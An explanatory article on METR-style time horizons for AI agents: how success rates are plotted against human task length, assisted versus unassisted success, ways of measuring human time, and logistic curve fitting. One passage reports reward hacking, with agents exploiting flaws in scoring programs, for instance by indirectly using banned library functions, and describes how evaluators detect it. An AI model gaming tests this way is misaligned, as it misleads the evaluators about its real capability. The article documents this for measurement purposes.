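# How AI agents' success rates are reported by human task length, with and without human help

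## What a success curve by human task length shows

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Researchers measure how capable agents are by giving them tasks and counting how many they finish. Since 2025, many researchers have also sorted the tasks by how long a skilled person would need and reported a success rate for each length. Plotted against task length, these rates form a success curve, which usually starts high for tasks of a few seconds or minutes and falls as the tasks get longer. Some curves describe agents working alone, while others come from workplaces, where a person may step in partway through a task. To interpret a workplace curve, readers need to know whether a task the agent finished with help counts as a success.

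The older practice is to report one score for a whole benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. That score depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes and 10% of those that take a person a day. It would score 74% on a benchmark of 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, but only 26% on a benchmark of 20 short tasks and 80 long ones.

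There are further problems, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out when they proposed human time as a yardstick. They work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Benchmark developers often pick tasks because current models fail at them, which skews any comparison with people. New models also reach the top of each benchmark quickly, so no single one is much use for comparing GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the models of 2025. Their own collection is a fair illustration of what an average leaves out. It held 170 tasks, of which 66 were single steps taking a person 30 seconds or less, while the longest took 30 hours. The newest models they tested completed about half of the collection. From that figure alone nobody could tell whether the failures were bunched among the long tasks or scattered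 throughout. (They were bunched: success fell as human time rose.)

### Human time, runs and buckets

Human time is the measured or estimated time that a suitably skilled person needs for a task. It puts very different tasks on a scale that most readers know from their own work. In the collection that Kwa and colleagues used, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to infer the rules from, takes 56 minutes. At the far end, it takes eight hours to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. The scale is rough, since tasks with the same human time can differ widely in how hard they are for a model.

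People confuse the human length of a task with the agent's own running time, which is a separate quantity. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's records of its own researchers, described tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours". The hours in those records are estimates of how long a person would need, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly reported. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page METR updates as it tests new models, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

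There also needs to be a rule for what counts as one task, or anyone could make a very long task by combining short ones. METR requires a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system for many hours counts as a long task when each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

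A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It can involve many steps, and in its tests METR limits the time and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that each run can use. An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so METR makes six runs per task. Kwa and colleagues made about eight.

Evaluators can group tasks into time buckets, such as two to four hours, and report the average success rate in each. They can also fit a smooth curve through all the results. METR does this with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the human task length at which the fitted curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates that an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

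METR's breakdown of the results near that horizon shows that success varied widely between tasks. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average therefore describes the group reasonably well but most of the individual tasks badly, and it doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on any two-hour task. For someone with a particular two-hour job to hand over, knowing which third it belongs to would be more useful than knowing the average.

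METR (2026), a note by a co-author of the original study, describes a time horizon as the amount of sequential human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time an agent can work unattended.

### Success with and without help

An intervention is a human message or action during a task that corrects, redirects or unblocks the agent. Researchers differ on what counts, such as whether to include answering the agent's question or merely approving a command. Success is unassisted if the agent completes the task after the initial request with no interventions, and assisted if it completes the task after one or more.

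Unassisted success is also called one-shot success, a term that can mislead because it rules out only human help after the request. The agent may still try something, see it fail and try something different within the run, and this ability accounts for part of the progress so far. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that an agent built on GPT-4 had got stuck repeating failed actions in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for an agent built on o1, a later OpenAI model.

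Elsewhere in machine learning, "one-shot" often describes a prompt with one worked example, or a system that learns a category from one instance. METR uses the term in another sense when it explains that agents are fast because they can often write a piece of code in one go, without the rounds of revision that a person needs. An agent that rewrites its program five times without help before handing it over has achieved one-shot success by the definition in usage studies, but has not worked in one shot in METR's sense.

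### One hundred tasks, five rates

When people are allowed to help an agent, a single bucket of tasks has several success rates, which can differ by a factor of two. For example, a hypothetical bucket might contain 100 tasks that each take a human two to four hours, and the agent attempts each task once.

| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30 | 18 | 48 |
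| One or more interventions | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| All tasks | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The unassisted success rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%. A manager can use this rate to estimate how often staff can hand over a task of this kind and get it back finished with no further effort. The overall success rate, 62%, measures what agents and people achieved together, and it depends on how much help these particular people chose to give.

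A third figure is the share of successes that involved help, which is 32 out of 62, or about 52%. Reports tend to call this the share that "needed" help, which slightly overstates what was counted, because an agent might have recovered without the message it received. The figure also excludes failures, so adding a thousand failed tasks to the bucket would not change it.

Published results come in both forms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave a share of successes, reporting that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour bucket had involved at least one intervention. In November the company gave a share of tasks for the same bucket, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported as 35% completed without human intervention. The September figure doesn't mean that agents complete about half of the tasks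 alone, because it counts only successful tasks. In the invented bucket, mistaking a share of successes for a share of tasks would turn an unassisted success rate of 30% into 48%.

OpenAI left tasks with no clear outcome out of its September figures, which also changes the denominator. If the hypothetical bucket had contained another 25 such tasks, the true unassisted success rate over all 125 could be anywhere from 24% (if none of the 25 was an unassisted success) to 44% (if all of them were).

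The table's rows give the two remaining rates. The agent succeeded on 30 of the 48 tasks without an intervention (62.5%) and 32 of the 52 tasks with one (61.5%). These rates seem to suggest that help makes no difference or even does slight harm.

The counts alone do not show whether human help raised or lowered the success rate, because people mostly step in when a run is going badly, not at random. If all 52 of the runs in which someone intervened would otherwise have failed, help saved 32 of them and raised the success rate for the whole bucket from 30% to 62%. If, less plausibly, all 52 would otherwise have succeeded, intervention caused 20 failures and lowered the rate from 82% to 62%. The table is consistent with both cases, so the effect of help could be anywhere between a gain of 32 percentage points and a loss of 20. Favouring the upper end requires outside knowledge about why people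 intervene.

For the same reason, 62.5% is a poor guide to how agents would do without help. It covers only the 48 tasks in which people didn't intervene, mostly because they saw no need to, but in some cases because they abandoned the task or checked it too late. The 30% figure is likely to be too low instead, because it doesn't count any task with an intervention as a success, even if the agent would have finished it anyway. Agents working entirely alone would therefore have succeeded on at least 30% of the tasks in this bucket, assuming that the untouched runs would have gone the same way.

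Measuring the effect of human help requires randomly assigning who gets it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot of a closely related design. The researchers gave every participant up to eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had reached after eight. Because the assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute that difference to the model. But every participant worked with an AI, so the pilot compares models and cannot measure what the human contributed.

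### Test suites and usage records

Success curves draw on two kinds of source. One is the test suite, a fixed collection of tasks on which evaluators run each agent under the same conditions. They write the scoring rule in advance and, for most tasks, have times from people who attempted the same work. Nobody helps the agent during the run. The METR note points out that its suite has no tasks involving back-and-forth with a human, so the second row of the table above would be empty and the unassisted and overall success rates would be equal. Evaluators can also give next year's agent the same tasks, and a higher curve then reflects a better agent or a better scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps).

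This control requires tasks to be self-contained and usually scorable by a computer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that suites therefore favour clearly defined problems over the messier work of real jobs. METR's newest measurements, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, widen the range by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

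The other source is the usage record, a log of agents doing work that somebody wanted done. People choose the tasks, word the requests and step in when they see fit, so there is data for all four cells of the table. But usage records lack most of what a suite provides. Usually nobody has timed a person doing the same task, so human time has to be estimated. There is also no scoring rule, so someone has to judge afterwards whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI used a classifier that is itself an AI agent to make that judgment.

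Some figures from usage records measure the share of work AI agents do rather than their success rate, so they can't be plotted on a success curve. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure weights tasks by human working time.

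The task mix in a usage record also changes over time, as people learn what agents are good for. In presenting its November figures, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise in success may not be due to better agents alone. In the invented bucket, if people learned to stop handing over 10 of the 18 tasks on which the agent failed without help, the unassisted success rate would rise from 30% to 33% and the overall rate from 62% to 69%, with no change in the agent.

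## How human time is measured or estimated, and what it means

A success curve needs a human time for every task on it. The most direct method is to pay skilled people to do the task and time them. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often use estimates from experts, from annotators who sort tasks into time buckets, or from language models. They can also infer human time from the pattern of which models succeed. Times from different methods look alike on a chart, but they can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same piece of work, largely because they rest on different assumptions about who does the work.

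### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, called baselines, totaling 2,529 hours, for their original collection of 170 tasks. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the longer tasks. These professionals worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others who tried the same task.

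METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalysed the data from this version in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR assigned each task a human time. Typically, about four people attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, for instance because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

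Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after six. METR leaves out the fourth attempt and takes the geometric mean of the other three times, which is the cube root of their product. The product is eight, so the task's human time is two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because people's times on a task are skewed, with a few very slow attempts that would dominate an ordinary average. They also found that the geometric mean predicts the models' success better. According to the METR note on the method's limitations, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

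Two groups of tasks needed different treatment. The shortest are single steps, some of which take a person less than two seconds, and METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. For these, METR's own employees used a purpose-built web page whose timer started after the general instructions and stopped when they answered. At the other end are seven machine learning research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. Here everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours became the pass mark for agents. The human time of these tasks is eight hours because that was the time allowed. (The participants could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.)

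Even a carefully measured time includes more than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up network port forwarding.

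### Whose time it is

METR times people who have the right skills but have not worked on the project before. It therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers (the staff who look after the code) and outside contractors took when they worked on the same handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Maintainers then graded the results. A score of 1 means that the fix was ready to merge into the code, 0.75 that it had only small blemishes, and 0.25 that it needed changes first.

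| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slight variant) | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. Four issues from one repository can't establish a general ratio. The lowest figure is also probably too low, because the contractor's fix for issue 8 still wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes. But the gap is far larger than the difference between two ways of averaging.

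The study also compared the two sets of times with the results of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The contractors' times were reasonably consistent with the models' success rates, but the maintainers' times predicted them poorly. For example, Issue 11 involved writing simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet no model managed it in about 30 runs. This comparison is the main evidence for reading METR's time horizons as the labour of a person with little context. The evidence is fairly thin because the contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools the repository used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The match in this small sample may therefore be partly luck.

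If the ratios held more widely, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed half the time on jobs that take an experienced maintainer between seven and 24 minutes. A maintainer who took "two hours" to mean two hours of their own work would greatly overestimate what the agent could do.

### Failed attempts

Counting only the people who succeeded makes the labels shorter, because slower workers are more likely to run out of time or patience before they finish. In the example above, the fourth person worked for six hours without finishing, so they would have needed longer than that. Entering even six hours for them would raise the geometric mean from two hours to two hours and 38 minutes.

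People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the original collection. On the longest tasks the success rate was often below half, and Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in these tasks' time labels, which they expect to be too short. Labels that are too short make agents look less capable than they are, because an agent that completes a ten-hour task might get credit for only a six-hour one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

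METR left out failed attempts because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an agent, such as a lack of expertise in the subject, interruptions or boredom. The pay scheme made this worse, since contractors could often earn more by guessing quickly or switching to another task than by persisting with a hard one. If someone abandons a task after ten minutes because another pays better, that attempt is weak evidence of how long the task takes. The true labels probably lie between METR's and those that would result from treating every failure as an honest attempt cut short.

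### People scored like models

The same failures lowered the baseliners' own time horizon when Kwa and colleagues scored them the way METR scores agents, by fitting a success curve to their attempts. METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so their 50% time horizon should have been around eight hours. It was about 1.5 hours, which is less than METR's estimate for GPT-5. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low and attribute it largely to the incentives to guess or give up.

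*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that uses METR's baseline data, argues for taking the human failures more seriously, since people also become less reliable as tasks get longer and harder. The curve fitted to METR's baseliners gives them a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and, if extended far beyond the data, about 3% on month-long tasks. Requiring an AI system to reach 50% on such tasks to count as matching people therefore seems hard to justify. The essay proposes comparing agents with people at each task length and reporting the length up to which the agent is more reliable. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. By this measure, horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

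The principle is sound, but METR's data can't support strong conclusions about the longest tasks. The proposed horizon is the task length at which the human and AI success curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a slight change in either one moves that point a long way. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this led to the headline *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. The result depends almost entirely on how hard people tried on the longest tasks, which they had the least reason to finish. A commenter in that discussion pointed out that if better-motivated people did about twice as well on those tasks, the horizon would shrink to 35.9 minutes.

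### Experts' estimates and annotators' buckets

Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. A co-author of the METR study, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the original baselines cost over $150,000. Four attempts at a single 100-hour task would take up to 400 hours, about a sixth of the total time spent on those baselines, and some of the people would probably fail.

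The longest tasks therefore have the fewest measurements. In the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. For the original collection, METR's researchers based such estimates on trial runs by people who hadn't followed the strict rules for baselines, and on the measured times of similar tasks. When METR enlarged the suite, it revised its time estimates for 26 of the existing tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the times of long tasks are more often "guesstimated" than those of short ones. Partly for this reason, she declined to take a horizon of about 12 hours literally (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

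The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 also have estimated human times, according to Newsroom America. Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long, but they make the newest part of the curve, where the strongest agents now are, depend heavily on the judgement of whoever sets them. Random errors would largely cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would shift the horizons of the best models more than those of older ones.

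Asking annotators to choose a time range takes less work than timing people and requires less precision than asking for a single figure. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as a checked subset of an older benchmark. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers annotated the issues, with three reviewing each one. Without doing the work themselves, they judged whether a fix would take under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. They placed 39% of the issues in the shortest range and 52% in the next, as Epoch AI reports in its review of the benchmark. Only three issues went into the longest range, so the set provides almost no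 data on the longest tasks, which are the hardest to time.

Kwa and colleagues compared these annotations with the times of METR's contractors and found that the annotators had underestimated the time needed for the easiest issues in particular. The annotators may not have been wrong, because they had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR's contractors had no such preparation. Lacking that preparation lengthens a ten-minute fix by a much larger proportion than a day-long one.

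### Estimates written by language models

Usage records contain too many tasks for people to label by hand, so researchers often ask a language model how long a person would have needed. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated this for tasks in 100,000 conversations, and the average was about 90 minutes without AI.

Anthropic also tested the method on tickets from software projects, comparing Claude's estimates with developers' own. On a logarithmic scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with the actual times, and the developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67 (quoted in METR 2026, a study of coding transcripts). Claude's estimates therefore accounted for a little over a fifth of the variation in log times and the developers' for just under half, so even people who know a project are rather bad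 at estimating how long its tasks take. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so a group of tasks it labelled "four-hour" might include some that really take a day.

METR's transcript study, which reached a more encouraging figure, covered 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. After another model condensed the long transcripts, GPT-5 identified which parts of the work had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce them. GPT-5 was instructed to ignore failed and abandoned work, as well as time spent managing the agents or fixing trivial bugs that an engineer wouldn't have introduced.

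METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by its own staff, most of them about their own transcripts. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, with a correlation of 0.83 on the logarithmic scale. The staff estimates were themselves guesses, so both sets could be wrong despite agreeing closely, and the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 estimates better than the developers in Anthropic's test. GPT-5's estimate was higher in most cases. METR suggests several reasons, including that GPT-5 tended to treat work as successful when the user had simply quit, and that staff are quicker than a generic engineer at the kind of work they specialise in.

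Agreement between models is an even weaker check. Epoch AI had three models from different companies estimate the human time for 7,524 pull requests (proposed changes to code) that had been merged into a public OpenAI repository. The models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. But on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and there were no true times to show which model was closest.

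If each time bucket covers a doubling, such as two to four hours and four to eight, a label that is wrong by a factor of 2.5 always puts the task in the wrong bucket. The same error is small on a chart that runs from seconds to days. Model-written labels can therefore separate ten-minute jobs from ten-hour ones, but they are too imprecise for fine comparisons between neighbouring buckets.

The instructions in both studies also describe a different person from the one METR times. For its transcript study, METR asked how long an experienced engineer with full context would take, and Epoch AI told its models not to count time spent learning the codebase. Under these rules, a fix that takes a maintainer five minutes should be labeled as about five minutes, while the same fix might be labeled as more than an hour in a test suite that relies on outside contractors.

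### Inferring human time from which models succeed

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposed a way to label new benchmarks without asking anyone about time. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of candidates together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the candidates are AI models and the questions are tasks. The chance that a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty *b* is

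P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *a* describes how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. When a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Difficulty on this scale has no natural unit. To convert it into time, Liu and colleagues took METR's original tasks, whose human times were available, and fitted a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

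Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. If a task takes a person 30 minutes, one that is two units harder would get a label of 30 × 2.26 × 2.26 minutes, or about two and a half hours. Liu and colleagues then applied the line to SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks, and report that the predicted times agree well with existing human annotations.

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Because METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, a line that fits well overall can still be wrong by a factor of several for individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's enlarged suite, difficulty for AI hardly changes between about two and 30 minutes of human time. If five-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for models, nobody can use the models' results to tell which take humans longer.

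The method also fails for tasks that no model has completed, where it would be most useful, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark they studied. Models may also succeed on a task because they saw the answers in training, which makes the task look easier and its inferred human time shorter. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason.

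A success curve built from inferred times would also be circular. The method assigns long human times to tasks because models tend to fail them, so the labels themselves would make models appear to fail on long tasks. Inferred times can help place several benchmarks on a common scale, but testing whether human time predicts success requires times measured or estimated independently of model performance.

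### Labour, difficulty and number of steps

Human time most literally means the labour an agent could replace, which depends on who would otherwise do the work. A successful fix to issue 1 saves 81 minutes for a company that would hire a contractor, but only five minutes for the maintainer, before subtracting the time spent checking it. Maintainers in the METR study took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each attempt, so even a fully correct fix could save the maintainer as little as a minute and a half.

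Usage records include some work that people wouldn't have done without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests, one METR staff member judged that work they wouldn't otherwise have done made up about 47% of the estimated human time. The agent produced something in those cases, but it didn't save the person that time.

People also use human time as a measure of difficulty. This is reasonable over a wide enough range, since tasks that take a person hours are much harder for agents than tasks that take seconds. The relationship is weaker over narrower ranges. Models failed at writing comments that took a maintainer five minutes, and they find two-minute and 30-minute tasks about equally hard on average. OpenAI also found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success on them, although price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours. The METR note on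 limitations mentions this result but has no explanation for it.

Human time is least reliable as a count of steps. As *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out, a task's duration depends on both how many subtasks it has and how hard they are. An engineer might spend eight hours making 200 routine edits or hunting for one obscure bug. Both would count as eight-hour tasks, but the first requires an agent that rarely makes mistakes, and the second requires one that can find the bug at all. Human hours also include reading instructions and looking up half-remembered commands, which agents do quickly or skip. An eight-hour task therefore may not give an agent eight times as many steps, or chances to fail, as a one-hour task.

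## How timed tests of unassisted agents are run and fitted

METR's time horizons are the best-known results from timed tests of agents working alone. Turning more than a thousand runs into a figure such as "two hours" involves many decisions, including which tasks to use, how much computing power an agent may use on each, what counts as a pass and which curve to fit to the results. These decisions made little difference to the overall trend in the first study. By 2026 the best agents were completing most of the tasks, and some of these decisions could change a model's horizon by several hours.

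### The tasks

The original 170 tasks came from three sets. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied its seven research tasks, each eight hours long. METR's staff wrote the other 66, single-step questions such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. These make it possible to measure models as weak as GPT-2, which couldn't do any of the other tasks. The staff wrote them without seeing any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the questions to the models.

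An HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. Similar tasks form families, such as making crosswords of different sizes. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't accidentally or deliberately train models on the answers.

The scale has a gap between the single-step questions, which take up to 30 seconds, and the HCAST tasks, most of which take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates across this gap, and horizons that fall inside it are imprecise. This imprecision affected models of the GPT-4 era but no longer affects the leading ones.

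### Tools, limits and repeated runs

For most models in the first study, METR used a simple scaffold that let the model run Python code and operating-system commands. The model wrote one command at a time, and the scaffold ran it and returned the output, until the model submitted an answer or reached its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold. At each step, o1 drafted a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and rated all six twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average rating.

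No person helps the agents at any point. METR adjusts its scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks. Adjusting them on the test tasks would raise the scores without making the agents better at new work.

A time horizon measures a model and its scaffold together. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes were within the margins of error, but in a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

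After the runs, METR checks that the token limit was high enough, since an agent that ran out of tokens might have finished with more. With six runs on each task, testing a model takes more than a thousand runs. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks down, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious results.

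### Deciding what counts as a success

A program scores every run. Many tasks have only two outcomes, pass or fail, but others have a continuous score, such as how fast the agent's code runs. METR converts these scores to passes and failures using a threshold for each task, normally the target that the human contractors also had to reach. An agent that falls just short gets the same result as one that achieves nothing, but an agent's success and a person's completion time then refer to the same standard of work.

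Agents can pass an automatically scored test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This process may not catch every case. One RE-Bench task bans certain functions from a programming library, and models sometimes used them indirectly in ways that the scoring program couldn't detect. Kwa and colleagues report that this had no meaningful effect on their results.

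### Fitting the curve

Each task now has a human time and a success rate for the agent, such as four passes in six runs. METR assumes that the two are related by

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

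The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of four to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. METR's model assumes that an agent's log-odds fall by the same amount each time human time doubles, so they fall as much from 15 to 30 minutes as from four to eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks of between two and 30 minutes.

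METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. This method penalises confident mistakes heavily. If an agent fails a task, a curve that gave it a 99% chance of success is penalised about five times as much as one that gave it 60%. A few unexpected failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which is one reason analysts have tried other shapes.

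If every task counted equally, large families of similar tasks would dominate the fit, even though an agent that can make one crossword can probably make the next. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task that is alone in its family, instead of 16 times.

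The method resembles item response theory, but it bases each task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' results. METR can therefore fit each agent separately, and testing a new model doesn't change the horizons of the old ones.

### A worked example

An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, whose log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human task length, would have the following predicted success rates.

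| Human time | Doublings from 60 minutes | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 | −1.8 | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds equal the logarithm of four, or about 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, that is 2.3 doublings below 60 minutes, which comes to about 12 minutes. The general formula, in METR (2026), a post on how modelling choices affect time horizons, is

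horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here β is 0.6 divided by the natural logarithm of two, or about 0.87, and the formula also gives 12 minutes.

The slope in this example is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a fall in log-odds of 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling of task length. Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so an agent's results on eight-hour tasks affect its estimated reliability on ten-minute ones.

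The calculated horizon becomes extremely short at higher success rates. This agent's 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The example also shows that a large rise in the horizon can mean a modest rise in success rates. If the horizon doubles to two hours and the slope stays the same, the success rate rises from 14% to 23% on eight-hour tasks and from 77% to 86% on 15-minute tasks. At this slope, one doubling raises the success rate by at most about 15 percentage points at any task length.

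### Confidence intervals

METR estimates its margins of error by bootstrapping. The January 2026 suite has about 80 task families, and METR draws the same number at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each chosen family, and the runs within each chosen task, in the same way. It recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this procedure 10,000 times and took their 95% confidence intervals from the spread of the results.

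Resampling only the runs would produce much narrower intervals, but they would not reflect the chance in which tasks METR included. If the long tasks in a suite happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long. Because this error affects all the models, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of growth than in any single horizon.

The intervals leave out some sources of error, including uncertainty about the human times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

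### Common misreadings

An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it can fail shorter tasks and complete longer ones. The agent in the worked example has a one-hour horizon, but it fails almost a quarter of 15-minute tasks and completes about one in seven eight-hour tasks. Someone who gave it ten of the 15-minute tasks should expect two or three failures, and if the outcomes were independent, the chance of all ten succeeding would be 7%.

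The 50% is a success rate on METR's technical tasks, though people also take it to mean that an agent can do half of someone's job. Unlike those tasks, most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR has found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, METR's human times are those of newcomers, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't imply that an agent can do an experienced engineer's day of work, even half of the time.

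### The first results, in 2025

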